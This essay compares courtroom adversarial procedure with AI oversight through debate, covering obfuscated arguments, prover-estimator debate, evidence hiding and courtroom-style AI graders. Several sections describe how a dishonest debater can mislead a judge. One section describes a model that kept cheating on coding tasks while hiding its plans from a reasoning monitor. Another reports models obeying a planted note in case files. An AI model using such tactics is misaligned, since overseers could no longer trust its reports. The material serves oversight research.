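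Lawyers are more negative when asked about litigation in general. In a survey by the American Bar Association's Section of Litigation, 82 percent called discovery too expensive and 51 percent said abuse was common. Their median estimate of discovery's share of costs in cases that never reach trial was 70 percent. Lawyers probably remember large, unpleasant cases more easily than small ones, and the section's members may also handle more of these large cases than other lawyers do. Lee and Willging's figures are better evidence about ordinary lawsuits because each lawyer described one particular case.

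### What changes when a model does the reading

Multi-model oversight usually has no discovery stage, but a proposer can still bury a critic in a long answer. The critic can cope with this much better than the bakery's owner can. If a page contains about 500 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) and reading a million tokens costs one dollar, a model could read the manufacturer's 200,000 pages for about $100, or a million pages for $500. It would probably also recognise that "thermal event" means a fire.

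Reading every page doesn't reveal every problem, though. Two test reports may each look fine but contradict each other, and 200,000 pages form about 20 billion pairs. A model can use searches to narrow down the pairs, but it can't be sure of catching every problem by reading the pile once.

A human judge can't read a million pages, and an AI judge may favour the debater who writes more, as Kenton and colleagues' judge did before they set word limits. But if each step of an explanation takes 20 words, a 150-word limit allows only seven steps, so a debater whose honest explanation needs 30 has to leave most of them out.

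A word limit doesn't help when an argument is short but too hard to check. For example, the claim that a certain 617-digit number is prime takes a few seconds to read, but checking it by searching for a factor could take longer than anyone can wait.

### Errors that neither side can find

Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano came across this problem in 2020, while testing debate with people instead of AI models. People who knew physics argued about physics problems in front of judges who did not. *Writeup*, an earlier post about the project, explains that experts facing non-expert judges stand in for AI models that know more than their supervisors. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

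The researchers found ways to stop several tricks. Some debaters, for instance, used an ambiguous word and later chose whichever meaning suited them. To prevent this, an AI developer could save a copy of the debater when it uses the word and let the opponent ask the copy what it meant. The researchers called this cross-examination. The copy wouldn't know how the debate had gone since, so it couldn't adjust its answer. Since the researchers couldn't copy people, they proposed that a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate answer instead.

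They had no solution for what they called obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments containing an error that neither the author nor the opponent can feasibly locate. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, the 617-digit number in the example above. A quick test shows that it has smaller prime factors, but in 2020 nobody could find them. A dishonest debater who denies that these factors exist can pick a suitable number *X* and claim separately that there are none below *X* and none above *X*. An honest opponent knows that at least one claim is false but can't say which, because that would require knowing something about the factors.

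Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to fool a judge for long. The honest debater can explain that failing to name a factor proves nothing, because factors are very hard to find. Their physics examples were more worrying because they looked like ordinary reasoning.

They also give a general recipe for such arguments. Suppose a debater has to defend a false conclusion *F*. The debater picks a claim *A* that is as likely to be true as false, then argues that *A* is true and that *A* implies *F*. If *A* is true, the second statement is false, because *F* is false. If *A* is false, the first statement is false. So exactly one of the two is false, and the debater doesn't know which. Splitting each statement again in a similar way gives four statements, one of them false. After ten rounds, only one of 1,024 statements is false.

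Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, one of which is false, and the judge has time to check 20, chosen at random. The judge has a 2 percent chance of finding the error. To have a 50 percent chance, the judge would need to check 500 steps.

The judge also learns almost nothing when an argument passes the checks. If half of all such arguments are sound and half contain one false step, 20 checks that find nothing wrong lower the probability that an argument is flawed only from 50 percent to 49.5 percent.

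The judge could refuse to trust any long argument, but honest arguments can be long too. Two of Barnes and Christiano's honest physics arguments each had around 30 steps before they were half written out. To rule for the honest side, a judge often had to be at least 99 percent sure of a single step, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable. If the judge's doubts about the steps are independent, being 99 percent sure of each of 30 steps means being only 74 percent sure that all of them are true. At 96 percent per step, that falls to 29 percent.

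An honest expert may sense a flaw in the opponent's argument but be unable to prove it. For example, people who have solved many physics problems learn which approaches tend to go wrong, but can't easily pass this intuition on to a judge. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident of far more things than they can prove to a layperson step by step.

They conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would be likely to expose it if it were wrong. Short arguments meet this condition, and so do robust ones, which reach a false conclusion only if many steps are false. If 50 steps of a 1,000-step argument had to be false, for example, 20 random checks would find at least one of them almost two times in three.

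The problem also weakens the mathematical case for debate, because Irving and colleagues' PSPACE result requires debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano argue that if the debaters can run only fast algorithms, the judge can trust only conclusions in MA. This class contains problems whose answers have a reasonably short proof that a fast algorithm can check using random choices.

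The evidence for obfuscated arguments is mostly worked examples. Barnes and Christiano could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had been studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the errors. The benefit of obfuscation was also less clear in free-form debates, because simpler tricks could be enough for a dishonest debater.

### Writing out every step

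One solution is to make the debater write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) describes a protocol in which one debater, Alice, writes down every step, each simple enough for a person to judge. Her opponent, Bob, reads them all and names one he thinks is false. The judge checks only that step, and Alice loses if it is false. If Bob doesn't object to any step, her answer stands.

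With the 1,000-step argument, the judge makes one check instead of 20 and catches the error whenever Bob finds it. Bob can find it because he can check each step separately. If Alice claimed that RSA-2048 had no smaller factors, she would have to write out the entire search for them, which no computer could finish.

The protocol is "doubly efficient" because it saves work for both the judge and the honest debater. For an argument with *T* steps, the honest debater's work grows only slightly faster than *T*, and the number of human judgments doesn't grow with *T*. This holds even if the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power.

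People don't always agree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a version that uses probabilities. In their example, Alice reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because of its methods. She must predict the chance that a person would agree the study is clearly flawed, say 75 percent. If Bob objects, the question goes to human raters. Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75 percent.

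This version works only if small errors in these probabilities can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number *K*, and the number of human judgments grows with *K*². Even when *K* is 1, the protocol in the proof requires about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. A practical version could presumably use far fewer, since a proof can, for convenience, use larger numbers than it needs.

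Both versions assume that the debaters can predict human judgments accurately, and that the whole argument is short enough for a model to write out. For a large computer program, the model would have to document how and why every part works. Barnes and Christiano had already pointed out that a developer with the resources for this could have another model check every step, without a debate. The advantage of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol is that a person, and not just another model, decides the disputed step.

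### Putting odds on the error

Prover-estimator debate, first proposed in 2025, is designed to avoid writing everything out. Bob only has to estimate how likely each part of Alice's argument is to be true, rather than find the error, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) corrects an earlier version whose main theorem contained an error.

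Alice, the prover, states her answer and divides the argument for it into a few smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each. Alice picks one claim, and in the next round she says whether Bob's estimate for it was too high, too low or about right, then divides that claim into smaller ones. This continues until the claim is simple enough for a person to judge. In the last round, the players compare Bob's estimate with the person's judgment, and in earlier rounds they compare it with the probability implied by his estimates for the smaller claims. Alice gains points if his estimate was wrong in the direction she named and loses points if it was wrong in the other direction, and Bob's score is the reverse of hers.

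One round of ten claims shows how this deals with obfuscation. Suppose one claim is false and neither player knows which. Bob says that each is 90 percent likely to be true. Alice picks one and says that his estimate is too low. Nine times in ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1 points, but one time in ten it is false and she loses 0.9, so her average gain is zero. If all ten claims are true and Alice knows it, she gains 0.1 every time. Bob's cautious estimates therefore lose him no points on average against a prover who is bluffing, but they do lose him points against one who knows the claims are true.

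Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice is honest and has a suitable argument, she can earn a positive average score whatever Bob does. They also prove that if she often answers falsely, some version of Bob can keep her average score low without using much more computing power than she does. Alice therefore does best by answering correctly. Both results concern averages over many questions, so the judge may still reward the wrong side in a particular debate.

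A suitable argument must be stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. In the example with ten claims, Bob could reject the conclusion by doubting each claim by 10 percentage points. If the argument depended on 1,000 claims that all had to be true, he could reject it by doubting each by only 0.1 percentage points. An honest Alice would then gain 0.001 points for proving him wrong.

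Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure an argument's stability with a number *ρ*. If each part of the argument has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong, the
probability that the conclusion changes is at most *ρε*. An argument that needs all ten of its parts to be true has a *ρ* of 10. An argument that relies on the majority of studies of a drug agreeing is more stable. Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that the drug works. Critics would have to overturn 100 of the 400, or a quarter, to remove the majority, so *ρ* is 4.

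A stable argument makes training faster. Suppose the players divide each claim into ten, three times over, which gives 1,000 claims at the bottom. If every claim has to be true, the developer would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful training signal. With a *ρ* of 4, about 4³, or 64, debates would be enough.

The protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the judge can't tell the correct ones from the wrong ones. This especially affects mathematical proofs, since one false step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having software such as Lean check the mathematics and using debate for the rest.

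Bob may also need a lot of computing power. Under the theorem, the amount he needs includes a factor of 2³*ᵠ*, where *q* is the number of smaller claims in each round. That factor is 512 for three claims but more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide her argument into very few parts at a time. The theorem also shows only that a good enough Bob exists. The proof's procedure for constructing him requires the right answers in advance, so a developer would have to find him by training.

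### A first attempt at training

Guan and Hou (2026) tried to do this with language models in *When Debate Fails*, presented at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Their models followed the 2025 version of the protocol and debated multiple-choice questions about passages that were often several thousand words long. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a small Llama model with one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Stronger models from OpenAI and Google stood in for the human judge.

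After each round of debates, Guan and Hou trained the estimator to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's rulings. Every fifth round, they used reinforcement learning to train the prover to score more points. Neither model learned much in up to 100 rounds. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

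In one debate from the three-billion-parameter run, the prover's smaller claims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 50 percent, even though it was given the passage. The theory assumes good estimates, stable arguments, players that respond well to each other and a reliable judge. Guan and Hou found problems with all four, including inconsistent rulings by the judge. A prover whose rewards are partly random has trouble learning which arguments work.

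Guan and Hou argue that the failure comes from how models learn, not just from their size. Their experiment can't separate the two explanations, because even their largest model was small by current standards. They also kept the debates short to save computing power, and they don't think the results refute the theory. Still, the estimator had an easier task than the theory requires, because Guan and Hou trained it directly on the judge's rulings. In the original protocol, it would have to learn from winning and losing.

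The experiment also didn't measure obfuscation, because nobody had planted hidden errors in the arguments. Guan and Hou recommend first making the judge's rulings consistent, then training the estimator on clear, well-formed claims, and only then letting the two models compete. After that, researchers could test whether long arguments with hidden errors mislead the estimator.

Document dumping can also be a problem in AI oversight, but it works differently. An AI critic can read a million pages cheaply, so volume is much less of an obstacle than it is for a litigant who pays lawyers by the hour. The main burden becomes verifying claims rather than reading them, and a dishonest debater can exploit that. So far, the practical evidence of this comes from human debaters, and nobody knows how readily AI models would learn to do the same.

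## Do advocates hide or distort the evidence they control?

A party can withhold a memo that only it has, and the other side may never learn that the memo exists. Burying the memo in 200,000 pages of documents would at least hand it over. Advocates can also change how evidence looks before the court hears it, by hiring an expert who favors their side or by rehearsing a witness.

### Evidence that stays in the prosecutor's file

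In 1958, Maryland prosecuted John Brady and Charles Boblit for murder. Brady admitted taking part in the crime but said Boblit had done the killing. His lawyer asked to see Boblit's statements to the police, and the prosecutors showed him several but withheld the one in which Boblit admitted the killing. Brady received a death sentence. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors deny a defendant due process if they withhold favourable evidence that is material to guilt or punishment, even if they act in good faith. Later rulings extended this rule to evidence that only the police have and to evidence that casts doubt on a prosecution witness.

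Evidence counts as material if there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result. Prosecutors have to predict this before the trial, without knowing what the defence will argue and usually while believing that the defendant is guilty. They can therefore hold back an important document in good faith. Most cases end in plea bargains, where the duty to disclose evidence is weaker. In *United States v. Ruiz* (2002), the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors don't have to reveal evidence that undermines their witnesses' credibility before a guilty plea.

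Breaches of the duty to disclose evidence are hard to detect because the person who could complain doesn't know what is missing. In 1985, New Orleans prosecutors tried John Thompson for an armed robbery. The robber had left blood on a victim's clothing, and a laboratory had found it was type B. Thompson's blood was type O, but the prosecutors never gave his lawyers the laboratory's report. The jury convicted him, and because of that conviction he chose not to testify at a separate murder trial, where another jury sentenced him to death. In 1994, a dying former prosecutor told a friend that he had hidden the blood evidence, and the friend kept quiet for five years. An investigator working for Thompson found the report in 1999, about a month before the planned execution. A new jury acquitted him of the murder in 2003.

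Gross, Possley and colleagues (2020), in *Government Misconduct and Convicting the Innocent*, studied 2,400 exonerations in the United States from 1989 to early 2019. Officials had concealed evidence that favoured the defendant in 44 percent of them. The rate for all prosecutions can't be inferred from this figure. Finding hidden evidence is one of the main ways to win an exoneration, so concealment is probably more common in these cases than in most. But nobody can count the cases in which the evidence is still hidden.

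Cen and colleagues describe a similar problem in lawsuits over AI systems. Courts expect people who request access to a system to show why they need it, but those people often can't show this without already having access.

### Experts who know who hired them

Suppose the oven manufacturer's expert testifies that the thermostat was safe. The lawyers may have picked an engineer who already thought so, or working for the manufacturer may have changed the engineer's opinion. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that studies of real cases show that experts are partial, but these studies can't explain why.

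In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, Murrie and colleagues (2013) ruled out the first explanation by assigning each expert to a side. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files, leading some to believe that the prosecution had hired them and others that the defence had. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the files came from four real cases, and experts who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the offenders as more dangerous.

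The gap was larger on the PCL-R, the more subjective of the two rating scales. Experts using it rate traits such as lack of remorse, which leaves more room for loyalty to affect the score. The Static-99R mostly counts facts such as age and earlier convictions.

Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a summary of a child abuse case and told them to imagine working for the defence, for a lawyer representing the alleged victim, or for the court. Their ratings of the child's credibility didn't differ significantly by side, but those working for the defence emphasised evidence against the child's statement more than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did. A structured method for comparing explanations made no significant difference. The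 participants earned a voucher worth five or seven euros and had no real client, so they probably felt less loyalty than a paid expert would.

### What cross-examination can catch

American lawyers may meet a witness before trial, go through the likely questions and suggest clearer wording. They may not help the witness lie, but that rule is hard to enforce because the meetings are private. English courts forbid lawyers to rehearse a witness's evidence in criminal cases.

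The traditional remedy is cross-examination, in which the opposing lawyer questions the witness. A witness who has learned a false story may contradict it when the questions come in an unexpected order. This works less well if the rehearsal has changed what the witness remembers, because the witness then sincerely believes the false story. In a 1974 experiment by Loftus and Palmer, students watched a film of a car crash and then estimated how fast the cars were going. A week later, 16 of the 50 students whose question had used "smashed" falsely remembered seeing broken glass, compared with 7 of the 50 whose question had used "hit".

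Cross-examination can also damage accurate testimony. Zajac and Hayne (2003) questioned five- and six-year-olds in the style of a cross-examination, and more than 85 percent changed at least one earlier answer. The children changed correct answers as well as wrong ones.

### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Several early experiments on debate gave the advocates sole control of the evidence. In the study by Michael and colleagues, the science-fiction stories hidden from the judge averaged about 28,000 characters. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 could be quotation. By the end of an average debate between people, the judge had seen only 3.5 percent of the story.

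*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used stories from the same collection but replaced the human debaters with AI models. The best debater, GPT-4-Turbo, wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model that couldn't see the story picked the most persuasive one. Debates lasted three rounds, with up to 150 words per argument, and consultants were again allowed twice as many words.

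| Advocates and judges | Judge alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: human advocates, human judges | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 advocates, human judges | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo advocates, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues: GPT-4-Turbo advocates, AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% |

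Judges chose between two answers, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. GPT-4 gained nothing from debate in 2023, partly because it debated poorly. It rarely addressed what its opponent had written, and 35 percent of the material it quoted in debates was repetition. As a consultant arguing for the wrong answer, GPT-4 fooled the judge 13 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for human consultants. The 13 percent figure offers little reassurance because models have improved so much since then.

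Michael and colleagues read through the roughly 25 consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict. In 52 percent of them, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. Much the same thing happened in Thompson's case, where one side controlled the evidence and the other didn't know what to ask for. In debate, an opponent who had read the same story could supply the missing passage. But in 46 percent of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence.

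Khan and colleagues found that selecting for more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies. When a single advocate controls the evidence, greater persuasive skill therefore seems to make judges more likely to err.

### What a verified quotation proves

Khan and colleagues used software to check quotations, as Michael and colleagues had. Radhakrishnan (2023) describes one version in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. The debater put each quotation between special tags, and a program searched the story for the same words. The program marked the quotation as verified if it found them and as unverified if it didn't, even if the debater had only made a small copying error. The judge was instructed to trust only verified quotations.

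Khan and colleagues tested how much checking quotations helped. AI judges became less accurate when debaters could argue but not quote, because lying was easier. They were more accurate when debaters could only quote than when debaters could do both, so the debaters' own words apparently helped the wrong side more than the right one. The check also depends on the judge following instructions, and some AI judges gave weight to unverified quotations despite being told not to.

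Verification stops a debater from inventing evidence, but it can't show what the debater left out. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) gives the example of a debate about why a family in a story was travelling through space. One debater said the family wanted to colonise new planets and quoted a woman who hoped to have enough babies to build a community. The other said the family wanted to make money and quoted a grandfather who boasted of having made a hundred million dollars. Both quotations were genuine, but neither settled the question. The grandfather might have made his fortune decades earlier, and a judge who can't read the story has to rely on the other debater to point that out.

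A second debater can help the judge without replying to the first. Arnesen and colleagues showed the judge two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's arguments, and this closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and ordinary consultancy. The same setup didn't close the gap in Elasky and colleagues' coding tests, where the judge could already see the solution. When the judge can't read the story being debated, much of the benefit probably comes from seeing evidence that a second debater selected.

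This works only if the opponent has the same access. In these experiments both debaters could read the whole story, as if Thompson's lawyers had been free to search the prosecutors' files. A critic that can't see the proposer's notes or test results is in a weaker position, more like that of the judge in a consultancy.

### When the judge can read it too

Hiding the stories from judges also makes debate look more useful than it is for judges who can see the evidence. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found little benefit from debate when the judge could see everything. When only the debaters could read an article, judges given a debate did better than judges given no help, but no better than judges who read the article.

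Elasky and colleagues conclude that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than checking it better. Debate can serve as a kind of discovery when the material is too long or too technical for the judge to read. If the judge can read the material, a developer should probably give it to the judge and use a critic to check evidence rather than find it.

Debate can also help people who already have views about the facts. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Among judges who started out strongly confident, 70.7 percent reached the right answer after a debate, compared with 63.4 percent after a consultancy.

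### Does a model come to believe its side?

The experts in Murrie and colleagues' study changed their assessments when they thought they had a client. A model that did the same would be a problem even if it hid no evidence, because it would misjudge which evidence mattered.

Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025), in *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, had two models summarise 200 Swiss court decisions in the role of a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side. The lawyers' summaries left out more facts than the judge's, but the omissions barely favoured the client. The defence lawyers' summaries included favourable facts only 1 to 4 percentage points more often than unfavourable ones, depending on which model did the scoring. Summaries written without an assigned role favoured the defence by about 5 points. But three legally trained readers who checked ten of the cases found most of the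 lawyers' summaries favourable to the client. The models playing lawyers were instructed to support their client, so the slant may only show that they followed instructions.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, came closer to measuring a change of opinion. Ten models held 60 debates on policy questions and privately estimated their chances of winning after each of three speeches. The average estimate rose from 73 percent to 83 percent. In 61.7 percent of the debates, both sides put their chances above 75 percent, although only one could win. When a model debated a copy of itself and knew that its chances were 50 percent, its estimate still rose from 50 to 57 percent. College debaters in an earlier study were also overconfident, giving themselves a 65 percent chance on average.

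This is weaker evidence than Murrie and colleagues' risk scores, because a debater can expect to win without believing that its side is right. But developers shouldn't treat a debater's confidence as a sign that its answer is correct, and an overconfident debater has little reason to concede.

Other results suggest that models at least partly keep their earlier opinions when assigned to argue the other side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, asked four models for their opinions on 145 moral and other contested questions before they debated. The models later argued more persuasively for the side they had already favoured. When they could choose a side and knew something about the judge's character, though, they tended to pick the side the judge would like. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) found that models with no assigned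 personality didn't show the motivated reasoning seen in people.

All these experiments assigned sides through instructions. A model trained for thousands of rounds on only one side might develop a more lasting slant. Self-play reduces this risk because the same model argues both sides.

A developer can also ask a fresh copy of the model to assess the evidence before assigning that copy a side. A court can't do this with a paid expert, who already knows who the client is. The fresh copy has no client to favor, though it may still have the model's ordinary blind spots.

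### Opening the advocate's files

Litigants have to ask the other side for documents and trust it to search honestly, but a developer can record every file a model opens, every test it runs and every word of reasoning it writes. If a proposer ran twelve tests on its code and reported only the ten that passed, the log would also show the two that failed. The developer could send that log to the critic automatically, so disclosure wouldn't depend on the proposer's judgment about what was material, the way disclosure under *Brady* depends on the prosecutor's.

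A log shows that a model opened a file, but not whether it understood what the file meant. The model's written reasoning might reveal this, but it isn't always a faithful record. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested five models on cases from the European Court of Human Rights, adding a fake note to the case file that told the model to find a violation whatever the facts were. The models obeyed in 73 to 96 percent of cases. Every model obeyed the note more often than it changed its verdict when the legal authority at issue was changed. A model can therefore cite an authority in its reasoning even though something else decided the verdict. The test used only about 30 cases per model, but the difference was large. Prasad and Nguyen also found that models' private reasoning sometimes didn't match the confidence they reported.

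Using a model's reasoning during training can make that reasoning less informative. In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it whenever a monitor found plans to cheat in its reasoning. Under strong pressure, the model continued to cheat but stopped writing down its plans. Sending a proposer's reasoning to its critic could have the same effect, because the proposer would lose reward whenever its reasoning exposed a flaw. Companies react similarly to legal discovery when they tell employees not to put certain things in writing. A developer could avoid this by using the reasoning only for occasional audits that don't affect rewards, but then the critic wouldn't benefit from it.

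A model can't so easily avoid leaving traces in its internal activity. Researchers can train a probe, a simple formula that looks for a pattern in this activity, to recognise when a model is being deceptive. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built one that caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive replies in their tests and raised false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary ones, but they didn't consider such probes reliable enough to depend on. Probes may work less well in debate, because an advocate can mislead the judge by quoting a passage accurately and leaving out the next page. A probe may also flag a model that is hiding nothing, because the model disagrees with the answer it was assigned to defend. No current method can list everything a model knows but hasn't mentioned.

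This legal failure also occurs in AI oversight, but in a different form. A model with sole access to the evidence can mislead a judge by leaving things out, as a prosecutor can. Giving an opponent the same access removes much of that advantage, and software can stop both sides from inventing quotations. The evidence that taking a side distorts judgment is weaker for models than for human experts.

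## What goes wrong when one side's job is to accuse?

The New Orleans prosecutors who hid the blood evidence in John Thompson's case had first decided to charge him. American prosecutors largely choose whom to charge and with what, and courts rarely review the choice. German prosecutors have less discretion because they must generally bring charges when the evidence is sufficient, and Italy's constitution has imposed a similar duty since 1948.

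Rehavi and Starr (2014) followed US federal cases from arrest to sentence and found that black defendants received sentences almost 10 percent longer than comparable white defendants arrested for the same crimes. Most of the gap came from prosecutors' initial charges. The odds of facing a charge with a mandatory minimum sentence were 1.75 times as high for black defendants.

Prosecutors can also overcharge, bringing more charges, or more serious ones, than the case deserves. In Kentucky, Paul Hayes faced two to ten years in prison for a forged cheque worth $88.30. When he refused to plead guilty, the prosecutor carried out a threat to charge him as a habitual criminal, and Hayes received a life sentence. The U.S. Supreme Court let the sentence stand in *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978).

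Prosecutors have career reasons to be harsh. Boylan (2005) found that US attorneys, who head the federal prosecutors' offices, went on to better jobs when their offices won longer prison sentences. Conviction rates made no clear difference. Most local chief prosecutors are elected. In western New York, McCannon (2013) found that felony convictions from the six months before such an election were 5 to 7 percentage points less likely to be upheld on appeal. This pattern suggests that prosecutors become less careful when they most need convictions, although appeals courts overturn convictions for many reasons besides innocence.

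The defence often lacks the time to catch the prosecution's mistakes. For *The Missouri Project* (2014), the accounting firm RubinBrown compared the hours that Missouri's public defenders spent on cases with the hours that a panel of experienced defence lawyers thought necessary. For serious felonies other than murder and sex crimes, the defenders spent 8.7 hours per case on work such as meeting the client and investigating, while the panel recommended 47.6. For misdemeanours, the figures were 2.3 and 11.7 hours. Defence lawyers may overestimate the time their own work needs, but that is unlikely to explain a roughly fivefold gap.

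### What a burden of proof costs

The law protects against careless accusations mainly by making them hard to prove. Jurors must presume the defendant is innocent, so they may not treat the charge itself as evidence. In an invented example, prosecutors charge 100 people, of whom 80 are guilty.

| Evidence against the defendant | Guilty | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50 | 1 |
| Moderate | 20 | 4 |
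| Weak | 10 | 15 |

A jury that convicts only on strong evidence convicts one innocent person and acquits 30 guilty ones. If moderate evidence is enough, it convicts five innocent people and acquits ten guilty ones. If all mistakes are equally bad, the lower standard is better because it leads to 15 mistakes instead of 31.

The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. By that ratio, the lower standard is worse, because its four extra wrongful convictions do as much harm as 40 wrongful acquittals and it prevents only 20.

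If a wrongful conviction is *k* times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the jury should convict when the probability of guilt is above *k*/(*k* + 1). Blackstone's ratio sets *k* at 10, so the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. Of the people with moderate evidence against them, 83 percent are guilty, which is below that threshold.

The same standard protects innocent people less well if prosecutors bring worse cases. Suppose that only 40 of the 100 defendants are guilty, and that strong evidence turns up at the same rates as before. The jury then convicts 25 guilty people and three innocent ones, so about 11 percent of those convicted are innocent, compared with 2 percent before. Real rates are very hard to measure, but Gross and colleagues (2014) estimated that at least 4.1 percent of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent.

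### AI systems with courtroom roles

Some AI systems with prosecutor and defender roles simulate legal cases, while others check what AI models produce. Success at simulating cases is weak evidence of success at checking AI output.

In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models act out Chinese criminal trials, playing the judge, prosecutor, defence lawyer, defendant and stenographer. They compared the resulting sentences with the real ones in 200 cases. The models matched the real court's decision on whether to grant probation in 73 percent of cases with the simulated trial and 50.5 percent without it. The trial barely affected whether the prison term fell within the right legal range (88 percent with it and 87 percent without). Legal experts compared the models with the judges and lawyers in recorded trials, and preferred the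 models in many respects.

These results show how well the system imitates real courts, whose sentences may themselves be unjust. The simulation also begins with a finished indictment, so the prosecutor model never decides whether to charge anyone. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to Chinese civil cases, with a plaintiff in place of the prosecutor. It used another model to rate the quality of the judgments and found them more reliable than judgments a model wrote directly from the facts.

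*CourtEval* (Kumar, Nargund and Sridhar, 2025) uses courtroom roles to grade AI-written text. A grader gives a score, a critic attacks the score, a defender answers the critic, and the grader reconsiders. In one example, human raters had given a text 2 points. The grader first gave it 3 and the critic pushed for 1, but the defender argued that 1 was too harsh and persuaded the grader to settle on 2.

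Kumar and colleagues measured how closely each system's scores followed human ratings, with 1 meaning perfect agreement in ranking. On news summaries, their system reached 0.621 with GPT-4o, compared with 0.592 for an earlier system with a critic but no defender and 0.517 for a single model. A defender seems to help a little, though the first two systems also differ in other ways. However, four rounds take about 12 times as long as asking a single model.

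CourtGuard, which checks replies against a written policy, gained less from having an attacker and a defender. Suleymanov and colleagues found that it was right 86 percent of the time on average across eight sets of test cases. A single copy of the same Llama model did equally well when it reasoned before judging.

*Let the Trial Begin* (Widyasari, Ang and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence of false accusations. It describes VulTrial, a system that looks for security flaws in computer code. A "security researcher" acts as prosecutor and lists possible flaws. A "code author" disputes each one or proposes a fix, and a moderator summarises the arguments for a review board. The system flags the code only if the board finds at least one flaw that is valid, severe and in need of an immediate fix.

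Widyasari and colleagues tested it on 435 pairs of very similar functions (short units of code), one flawed and one sound. The rates below come from their results for GPT-4o.

| System | Flawed functions flagged | Sound functions flagged | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 19.1% | 16.6% | 2.5 |
| VulTrial | 59.8% | 52.6% | 7.1 |
| VulTrial, trained code author | 20.9% | 15.9% | 5.1 |
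| VulTrial, trained moderator | 57.5% | 47.1% | 10.3 |

VulTrial found three times as many flaws as a single model, but it also flagged more than half of the sound functions as flawed, despite its strict standard. Overcharging probably contributed, because the prosecutor alleged about four flaws per function and one serious finding was enough to flag it. If the board had a 17 percent chance of upholding each baseless charge, independently of the others, it would uphold at least one of four 53 percent of the time.

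The defence was also weak at first, because the code author proposed fixes, which amounts to admitting the flaw, twice as often as it disputed the charge. After training on examples from 50 pairs, it disputed charges four times as often as it admitted them. False accusations fell sharply, but so did the number of real flaws found, and the system became slightly worse at telling the two kinds of function apart. Training the moderator to write shorter summaries helped more than training either advocate. GPT-4o is an old model and the pairs are unusually hard, so current systems should do much better, but they will still face some version of the same trade-off.

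### When most of the work is sound

Half of the functions in that test were flawed. In ordinary use, most outputs may be sound, in which case even a good critic would make more false accusations than true ones.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 outputs are flawed, and that a critic catches 90 percent of the flawed ones and wrongly accuses 10 percent of the sound ones. It makes 45 correct accusations and 95 false ones, so only about 32 percent of its accusations are right. If 500 of the 1,000 outputs were flawed, the same critic would be right 90 percent of the time. A developer who tests a critic on an even mixture will therefore overestimate how often its accusations are right when flaws are rare.

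If 5 percent of functions were flawed, the untrained version of VulTrial would make about 530 accusations per 1,000 functions, and 30 of them would be right.

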